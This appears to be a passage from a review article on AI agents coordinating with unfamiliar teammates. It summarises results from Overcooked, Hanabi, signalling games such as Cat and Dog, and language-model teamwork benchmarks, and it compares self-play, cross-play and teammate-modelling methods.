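In the Button Game, Alice sees a cat or a dog and presses one of several buttons. Each button has two bulbs, one for each animal, so Bob can always tell the animal from the bulb that lights, without any convention between them. Yet agents trained by self-play failed with new partners, because each Bob had learned about only the bulbs its own Alice used. A Bob trained with an Alice that pressed buttons at random got a perfect score with every partner.

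They then examined the original Overcooked. They trained ten agents by self-play, periodically had every pair play together, and saved every tenth state. Each agent still trained only with itself, but its episodes started from these saved states. The table compares this method with ordinary self-play.

| Kitchen | Cross-play score, ordinary training | Cross-play score, saved states | Self-play lead, ordinary training | Self-play lead, saved states |
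|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped room | 257 | 255 | 2 | 4 |
| Ring | 96 | 198 | 118 | 71 |
| Forced coordination | 138 | 193 | 61 | 8 |
| Counter circuit | 59 | 140 | 104 | 44 |

Gessler and colleagues conclude that failures in Overcooked come mostly from unfamiliar states and that the game is unsuitable for testing zero-shot coordination. The evidence is strong in the forced-coordination kitchen, but in the ring more than half of the gap remained, so some of it may reflect incompatible conventions. The saved states also came from games between the same agents that were later tested together, which could have prepared them for each other's habits.

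Some of the benefit of practising with varied partners in Overcooked may therefore come from seeing more states. This is less of a problem for the comparison between PPO, LIAM and MeLIBA, because all three trained with the same sets of partners. A teammate model helped even in the cramped room, where self-play agents already worked well together. The hand-written teammates in *JaxAHT* may explain this, because some only carry onions or only handle plates, and self-play is unlikely to produce such specialists.

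Gessler and colleagues also designed new kitchens in which cooks see only their surroundings and have to share information. In one, only one cook can see which recipe to make. It can press a button that shows the recipe to the other cook, but pressing it reduces the reward. Self-play agents avoided this penalty by inventing signals, such as putting an ingredient on a particular counter. They scored 154 with their training partners. With other partners (cross-play), they scored −55, because wrong deliveries lose points. Training from saved states raised the cross-play score only to −17. Other-Play scored 4, and Fictitious Co-Play did best with 46, but its self-play score was only 64.

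Other kitchens have no such button, and the cooks find out only whether each delivery was correct. Cooks who haven't played together then have to agree on signals as they play, so no fixed code will work with every partner. An agent that can infer how its partner uses signals should have an advantage, but none of the four training methods included a teammate model.

### Learning from a long history

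In-context reinforcement learning is one way to adapt during play. A network, usually a transformer, takes a record of many past steps or episodes as input and adjusts its behaviour without changing its weights. This has worked well in single-agent tasks. *Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (Jing, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested it with unfamiliar partners in the new version of Overcooked.

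One of the two main methods tested, Algorithm Distillation, trains a model to predict the next action in recordings of other agents' whole learning process, in the hope that the model will learn to improve as they did. The other, the Decision-Pretrained Transformer, is trained to predict what a fully trained agent would do, given a sample of experience with the same partner. The recordings came from PPO agents that learned with 80 trained partners, but the test partners followed four kinds of hand-written rules. Some test partners contributed very little on their own, while others could do most of the task.

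| Test | Algorithm Distillation | Decision-Pretrained Transformer | Random actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| New partners, familiar kitchens | 8.1 | 7.4 | 7.4 |
| New partners, new kitchens | 2.6 | 6.9 | 8.0 |

Neither method clearly improved during 100 episodes with the same partner. Histories of up to 10,000 steps, larger networks and a recurrent network made little difference. Telling the agents what their partner had done also made little difference, so the problem was not just that they couldn't see the partner's actions. Another method, which learned from the same recordings but tried to maximise reward, scored 8.3 in familiar kitchens and 3.4 in new ones. Scores were somewhat better with new partners of the same kind as the training partners, but the agents still showed little sign of adapting.

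The comparison of average returns with those from random actions is less meaningful than it looks. In four of the six familiar kitchens, an ego agent that acted at random still scored between 35 and 40 with the most capable partners, because those partners did nearly all the work. In one of the other kitchens, the transformers scored −18.0 and −23.4 with the least capable partners, while random actions scored 0. A random agent rarely delivers anything, so it avoids the penalty for wrong dishes. Jing and colleagues report raw returns, which don't show how much a best response could have scored. The lack of improvement over time is stronger evidence that the agents weren't learning about their partners.

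However, memory can support adaptation. The recurrent agents that Mon-Williams and colleagues trained adapted within one episode, and CooT, the network described earlier that adapts to recent play, did well in one Overcooked kitchen. The recurrent agents had an easier task, though, because they learned by acting rather than from recordings, most of them could see their partner, and their test partners resembled those in training.

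### Predicting people and playing with them

Tests with people are expensive and hard to repeat. *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses human proxies, agents that stand in for people, to test how well other agents play Hanabi. The researchers first trained networks to imitate the moves in 101,096 two-player and 46,525 three-player games from an online platform. These networks often failed in unfamiliar situations, so the researchers trained them further for reward, with a penalty for departing from the original networks' choices. The extra training reduced the share of three-player games that scored zero from about 71% to 0.3%.

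In games they had not trained on, the two-player proxies' most likely move matched the human player's 63% of the time, 3 to 8 percentage points below the imitators' rate. All the human players followed conventions from the same family, so the proxies represent only part of the range of human play. The researchers have not yet tested the proxies with people.

Other researchers can't download the proxies. They must register a test of 1,000 games in advance, and can train their agents on only 1,858 two-player and 1,221 three-player human games. A separate test measures how closely an agent's own action probabilities match human moves, and a lower loss means a better match. These are the two-player results.

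| Agent | Average score with proxies | Prediction loss |
|---|---|---|
| Off-Belief Learning, level 4 | 21.04 | 1.33 |
| Best response to an imitation network | 19.41 | 10.82 |
| Fictitious Co-Play | 14.01 | 3.52 |
| Other-Play | 13.91 | 7.81 |
| Imitation followed by training for reward | 12.76 | 0.96 |
| Self-play | 10.16 | 12.60 |
| Imitation network | 2.12 | 0.86 |

The imitation network predicted human moves best and had the lowest score. An agent trained to respond to this kind of network predicted human moves very badly but scored 19.41. The loss exaggerates the difference, because an agent that nearly always chooses one action gets a very large loss whenever a person chooses another. The test also measures whether an agent plays like a person, and the best response to a person may be to play differently. The imitation network was evidently a useful teammate model even though it played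 very poorly.

The best-response agent scored higher when it practised with a better model, an imitation network trained on the full collection of games. Its score rose from 19.41 to 22.59 with two players, close to the 22.76 that the proxies earned with each other, and from 11.89 to 18.80 with three. This is fairly direct evidence that improving a teammate model can raise performance, although the proxies had learned from the same games, which probably made the gain larger. But Off-Belief Learning, which avoids arbitrary conventions and uses no human data, scored 21.04 in the two-player game, better than modelling the players from only a small sample of human games.

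### When a model pays

A teammate model can raise reward only if the best response varies with the teammate. The fast ego agents in the kitchen experiment had little to gain from knowing their partners' speeds and learned to ignore those speeds.

The teammate's behaviour also has to reveal the difference early enough to be useful. Suppose recognising a teammate adds 3 to the reward each round, as it can in the left-right game, but takes ten rounds. The total gain is then 270 over 100 rounds, 30 over 20 rounds and zero over ten.

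Even then, an explicit model adds nothing if the policy already captures the difference, as recurrent PPO may have done in foraging. Similarly, in *Learning When to Cooperate Under Heterogeneous Goals*, a model added little when the ego agent already had a fairly clear signal of its teammate's goals. These conditions don't explain why LIAM and MeLIBA hurt performance in Mini Hanabi, so a model can meet all of them and still make learning harder.

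A designer can largely check whether a teammate model would help before building one. The designer can train a best response to each of several likely teammates, then test each best response with the other teammates. If the best responses all do equally well, telling the teammates apart would add little. If they don't, the designer can train a recurrent agent with all the teammates and compare its return with each teammate to the return of that teammate's best response. The difference is roughly the most that a model could add, if the best responses are good enough to trust.

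## Can language models work with unfamiliar teammates?

The agents described so far mostly learned their task by practising it, often for tens of millions of steps. A large language model can attempt a new task from a written description, without practice. It has also already learned something about how partners behave, because its training text contains many examples of people cooperating and following conventions.

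These expectations can help strangers coordinate. If two people have to name the same number from 1 to 100 without talking, many choose 1, 50 or 100. Game theorists call such an obvious choice a focal point. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) tested more than 20 language models on questions of this kind that people had already answered in Amsterdam and Nottingham. The main comparison used older open models, such as Llama 3.3 and GPT-oss. When asked to coordinate, these models were competitive with people on the Amsterdam questions but did clearly worse on the Nottingham ones, where the obvious answer often depended on culture. Prompting them to choose the option most culturally relevant to humans brought them up to human level or above on both sets.

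### Nine small games

In *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026) tested whether models from different developers could coordinate the first time they played together. The models acted as either text agents or code agents. A text agent reads the rules, its role and the history of the game, then picks one action at a time. A code agent reads only the rules and writes a program for both players. Each half of the program can then play with its other half (self-play) or with half of another program (cross-play). The researchers explained the cross-play test in the prompts and asked the agents to do well in it.

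Each of the nine games isolates one difficulty. In one game, two agents enter a narrow tunnel from opposite ends, and one has to let the other through. In another, both must cross a bridge that collapses if they stay on it together for too long. The table shows code agents' average scores in four games with a safe option, which earns a fixed reward without any convention.

| Game | Safe option | Self-play | Cross-play, same model | Cross-play, different models |
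|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat and Dog | 5 | 9.8 | 2.4 | −0.5 |
| Similar game over ten rounds | 50 | 96.3 | 76.2 | 25.5 |
| Tiny Hanabi | 8 | 9.5 | 7.4 | 6.5 |
| Tiny Hanabi, symmetric version | 8 | 9.9 | 9.5 | 9.5 |

The two versions of Tiny Hanabi show how action names can help or hurt coordination. The first player holds card 1 or card 2 and can signal which by choosing action A or C. In the symmetric version, either signalling convention earns 10. Nearly all the code agents chose the alphabetical one, A for card 1 and C for card 2, and beat the safe reward of 8 that a method like Off-Belief Learning would get. In the original version, only the reverse convention, C for card 1 and A for card 2, always earns 10. Some code agents used it and others kept to alphabetical order, so together they did worse than if they had all played safe.

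### Cat and Dog

This is the game that Hu and colleagues used to illustrate Off-Belief Learning. Alice can reveal the animal to Bob, for a net reward of 5, or signal with the light, which earns 10 if Bob guesses right and −10 if he guesses wrong. If Bob reads the light as she intended with probability $q$, and always guesses, signalling earns on average

$$10q-10(1-q)=20q-10.$$

Signalling beats revealing only if $q$ is above 0.75, and nothing in the rules gives Alice a reason to be that confident.

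In one game, Google's Gemini 3 Pro played Alice and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 played Bob. Gemini wrote that neither code was inherently better and that revealing the animal would guarantee 5. It still chose to signal, using "light on" for a cat, and argued that a rational partner would also try for 10. GPT-5.2 took "light on" to naturally mean a dog, as a kind of warning. It never raised the option of declining to guess, which would have earned 0.5.

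Gemini 3 Pro used the same code consistently, so it did well with copies of itself. Other text agents sent uninformative signals. As Alice, Grok 4.1 Fast and Qwen3-Max-Thinking turned the light on no matter which animal they saw, so Bob could be right only half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast averaged −0.75 with a copy of itself.

GPT-5.2 revealed the animal about 75% of the time. When Hayler and colleagues told it that its partner was an identical copy, it revealed the animal only about 5% of the time and turned the light on the rest of the time. Two copies could have earned 10 if both had defaulted to the same code, but GPT-5.2 had no consistent default.

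The same kind of failure appeared in a small version of Hanabi, mostly because players assumed different conventions. Hayler and colleagues report that the strongest agents in *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (Ramesh, Jayakumar and colleagues, 2026) averaged about 15 points in full Hanabi, even with extra software to help them make deductions. The best trained agents score over 24 in cross-play.

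### Newer models and more reasoning

Many language models can write out a longer chain of reasoning before they answer. GPT-5 mini's average score in Cat and Dog fell from 3.2 with little reasoning to 0.9 with a lot, because it more often invented a shared convention. With three newer models, more reasoning made Alice reveal the animal more often, but the size of the increase varied greatly between models.

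| Model | Reveals, low reasoning | Reveals, medium | Reveals, high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0% | 13% | 74% |
| Grok 4.5 | 26% | 46% | 49% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6% | 6% | 11% |

Newer and larger models weren't reliably better either. GPT-5.6 Sol revealed far less often than GPT-5.2. Qwen3-14B nearly always revealed, while the much larger Qwen3-Max-Thinking signalled. Gemini did improve, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 5 in all 20 of its games as Alice, which is possible only if it revealed every time.

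Aharon and colleagues also found no clear benefit from more reasoning. GPT-oss-120B often wrote an elaborate justification and then picked the first option on a shuffled list.

Hayler and colleagues tested models from the GPT-5, Claude 4.5 to 5, Gemini 3 and Grok 4 generations, along with DeepSeek V3.2 and several open models. They didn't test the GPT-6, Gemini 4 or Claude Fable models, and results changed so erratically from one version to the next that it is hard to guess how these newer models would do.

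### Misjudging the partner or missing the problem?

These failures have at least two possible explanations. The agent may have a poor model of its partner, or it may not notice that the two of them have no convention. Hayler and colleagues think both contribute but say their experiments can't separate them.

The reasoning in the failed game suggests that the two players made different mistakes. GPT-5.2 treated its own reading of the light as the natural one, so it seems to have missed that the choice of code was arbitrary. Gemini noticed this but acted as if its partner would probably make the same choice, which looks more like a bad prediction. An agent that turns the light on for both animals may be making a more basic mistake, since it has apparently not considered what it would have done if it had seen the other animal.

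We could find out more by asking Alice for her estimate of $q$ before she acts. If she said 0.9, the error would be in her model of Bob. If she said 0.5 and signalled anyway, she would have predicted Bob reasonably well and then made a bad choice.

### Shared written principles

Hayler and colleagues propose that every developer add the same short text, called a coordination-friendly definition, to their language model's prompt. This text would serve the same purpose as the shared training rule behind Other-Play and Off-Belief Learning. In the version they wrote by hand, the agent must avoid any action that relies on a signalling code that an equivalent code could replace, or on roles that the players could swap.

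In Cat and Dog, the researchers paired four models in all 16 combinations and ran five games for each. Adding the definition alone raised the average score from 3.3 to 5, and every pairing averaged exactly 5. Showing the models worked examples from three other games raised the average only to 4.3.

This result suggests that the models can recognise an arbitrary convention when told to look for one. It doesn't show that they have learned to predict their partners better, because an agent can follow the rule without modelling its partner.

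The definition lowered scores in the ten-round game, which replaces the animals with levers and the light with shapes. A pair that guesses in the first round averages 0 for that round, but then both players know which lever the signal went with and can earn 10 in each of the other nine. That gives an average total of 90, compared with 50 for revealing every time. Without the definition, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.2 averaged 96 and 83 when paired with copies of themselves. With the definition, both scored 50 because they revealed in every round.

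The definition also made little difference to code agents in most games and did not raise text agents' scores in the small version of Hanabi. An automated search produced a shorter definition, in which agents should prefer actions that make sense under several interpretations the partner might have. This version improved Grok 4.1 Fast's overall results more than the hand-written one did.

### Recognising a teammate's type

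A language model can also model the teammate while a conventionally trained policy chooses the actions. *RECOLLAB* (Wallace, Siddique and Cao, 2025) tested this in Overcooked with GPT-5 and five types of teammate, such as one that had learned to favour picking up plates. For the first 20 of 400 steps, the ego agent used a default policy. A program then summarised the teammate's behaviour in words, and GPT-5 compared the summary with descriptions of the five types and picked one. For the rest of the episode, the ego agent followed the best response it had already learned for that type.

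The full method, ReCollab, also gives GPT-5 five similar examples from recorded games with known teammates. The table shows how often each method named the right type, followed by the average return.

| Method | Cramped room | Asymmetric kitchen | Ring |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 without examples | 66%, 103 | 39%, 150 | 35%, 66 |
| ReCollab | 92%, 121 | 77%, 182 | 96%, 146 |
| PLASTIC | 81%, 119 | 69%, 201 | 58%, 134 |
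| Logistic regression | 96%, 130 | 69%, 201 | 81%, 140 |
| Agent that knows the type from the start | 188 | 272 | 188 |

Without examples, GPT-5 did worse than PLASTIC, the Bayesian method described earlier, in all three kitchens, so its general knowledge was not enough. With examples, it was the most accurate in two kitchens but had the highest return of the four methods in only one, by a margin well within the variation between runs. Logistic regression, a simple statistical classifier, did about as well using the same measurements of the teammate's behaviour, so those measurements probably explain much of GPT-5's performance with examples.

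Accurate classification also didn't guarantee a high reward. In the cramped room, logistic regression was right 96% of the time but earned only 130 out of a possible 188. The default policy ran for 5% of the episode, so lost time alone can't explain the gap. Wallace and colleagues suggest that a pair can get stuck in poor cooperation that began during the opening phase. Every test teammate belonged to one of the five known types, so these results don't show what GPT-5 would do with a new type.

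### Partners that adapt

*NestRL* (Biswas, Kalwar and colleagues, 2026) tested a more recent model, GPT-6.1 Sol, as a player. In the paper's version of Overcooked, two cooks must agree on one of three recipes without talking. GPT-6.1 Sol chose actions such as "chop" or "deliver", and a simple program worked out the movements. The model played five episodes in a row with each partner and received a summary of the earlier ones.

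GPT-6.1 Sol succeeded every time with partners that always made the same recipe. The researchers then tested it with partners that had learned to adapt, and compared it with NestRL, an agent they had trained with other adaptive partners.

| Adaptive partners | GPT-6.1 Sol | NestRL |
|---|---|---|
| Can make every recipe | 89% | 82% |
| Can make only some recipes | 33% | 77% |

The first kind of partner tends to wait and then follow, so the ego agent only has to pick a recipe and start. With the second kind, the ego agent has to find out what its partner can make. NestRL learned to pick up an ingredient, watch how its partner reacted, and switch if necessary before putting anything on the plate. GPT-6.1 Sol learned about these partners slowly, with its success rate rising from 16% in the first episode to 46% in the fifth.

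LIAM and four other methods trained only with fixed partners succeeded between 28% and 41% of the time, about as often as GPT-6.1 Sol. The result therefore doesn't show that language models are worse than trained agents in general at working with unfamiliar teammates.

### When teammates can talk

Alice and Bob's game would be trivial if Alice could tell Bob "cat", but talking helps only if both agents understand the words in the same way. *The Collaboration Gap* (Davidson, Fourney et al., 2025) tested this with 32 models on 6 × 6 mazes. Two agents each received a map with about half the squares hidden, and together the maps showed the whole maze. The agents could write whatever they liked to each other for up to 50 turns, but had to agree on every move. The score was the share of the distance to the goal that they covered, so 1 means they reached it.

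Half the models solved the mazes almost perfectly when they worked alone with the full map. About a third did significantly worse when they worked alone with two half-maps. Nearly all did worse when they had to work with a copy of themselves.

In one failure, a copy of Grok 3 gave positions as row then column, and the other copy read them as column then row. The start (1,1) and the goal (5,5) are the same in either order, so nothing revealed the mismatch.

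Performance depended heavily on which model spoke first. OpenAI's o3 and the weaker GPT-4.1 mini together scored 0.77 when o3 opened the conversation and 0.62 when GPT-4.1 mini did. In the opening message that Davidson and colleagues examined, o3 defined a coordinate system, stated the starting position and asked for the missing information. When GPT-4.1 mini opened less clearly, o3 partly copied its style.

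To reduce the gap, the researchers had o3 write only the first message and let two copies of a weak model finish the task, which raised the score substantially. Bringing in o3 later helped less the more messages the weak models had already exchanged. An agent that can communicate can therefore create the convention it needs, but it has to identify at the start that the pair needs one.

All of those models are now old. In *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence*, Wu, Pappu and colleagues (2026) tested 18 more recent ones on 240 tasks in which a team could talk. One teammate followed a script designed to cause a problem, for example by not mentioning a crucial fact or by pushing for a bad deal. The researchers scored each model only on tasks it could solve alone when given all the information.

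| Model | Score with a cooperative teammate | Score with a difficult teammate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 96.8 | 76.6 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 97.9 | 76.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 96.7 | 65.3 |

These models were good at getting information out of a teammate. Five leading models, including these three, passed 88% of the tests in which a teammate held a key fact without realising that it mattered. They did much worse when negotiating how to share supplies or other goods. They asked about the teammate's needs in 99% of runs but accepted its inferior offer in 81%, and reached the best deal for the team in only 14%. On average, the deals they accepted were still worth 95% of the best possible total. With more reasoning, five of the six models tested scored 3 to 6 points higher overall, but models became more likely to give in during negotiations.

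Wu and colleagues also checked whether models had noticed the problem before they failed. Across all 18 models, they had noticed it in at least 45% of failed runs. When the task was to help a struggling colleague or take on a job that nobody owned, they had noticed it in only 12%. In negotiations and several other kinds of task, they had noticed it in most failed runs.

Language models may not make good use of an expert teammate even when they know who it is. *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (2026) gave teams of language models a survival exercise in which one member had all the relevant expertise. The teams did substantially worse than that member would have done alone, even when the others were told in the prompt who the expert was and urged to defer to it.
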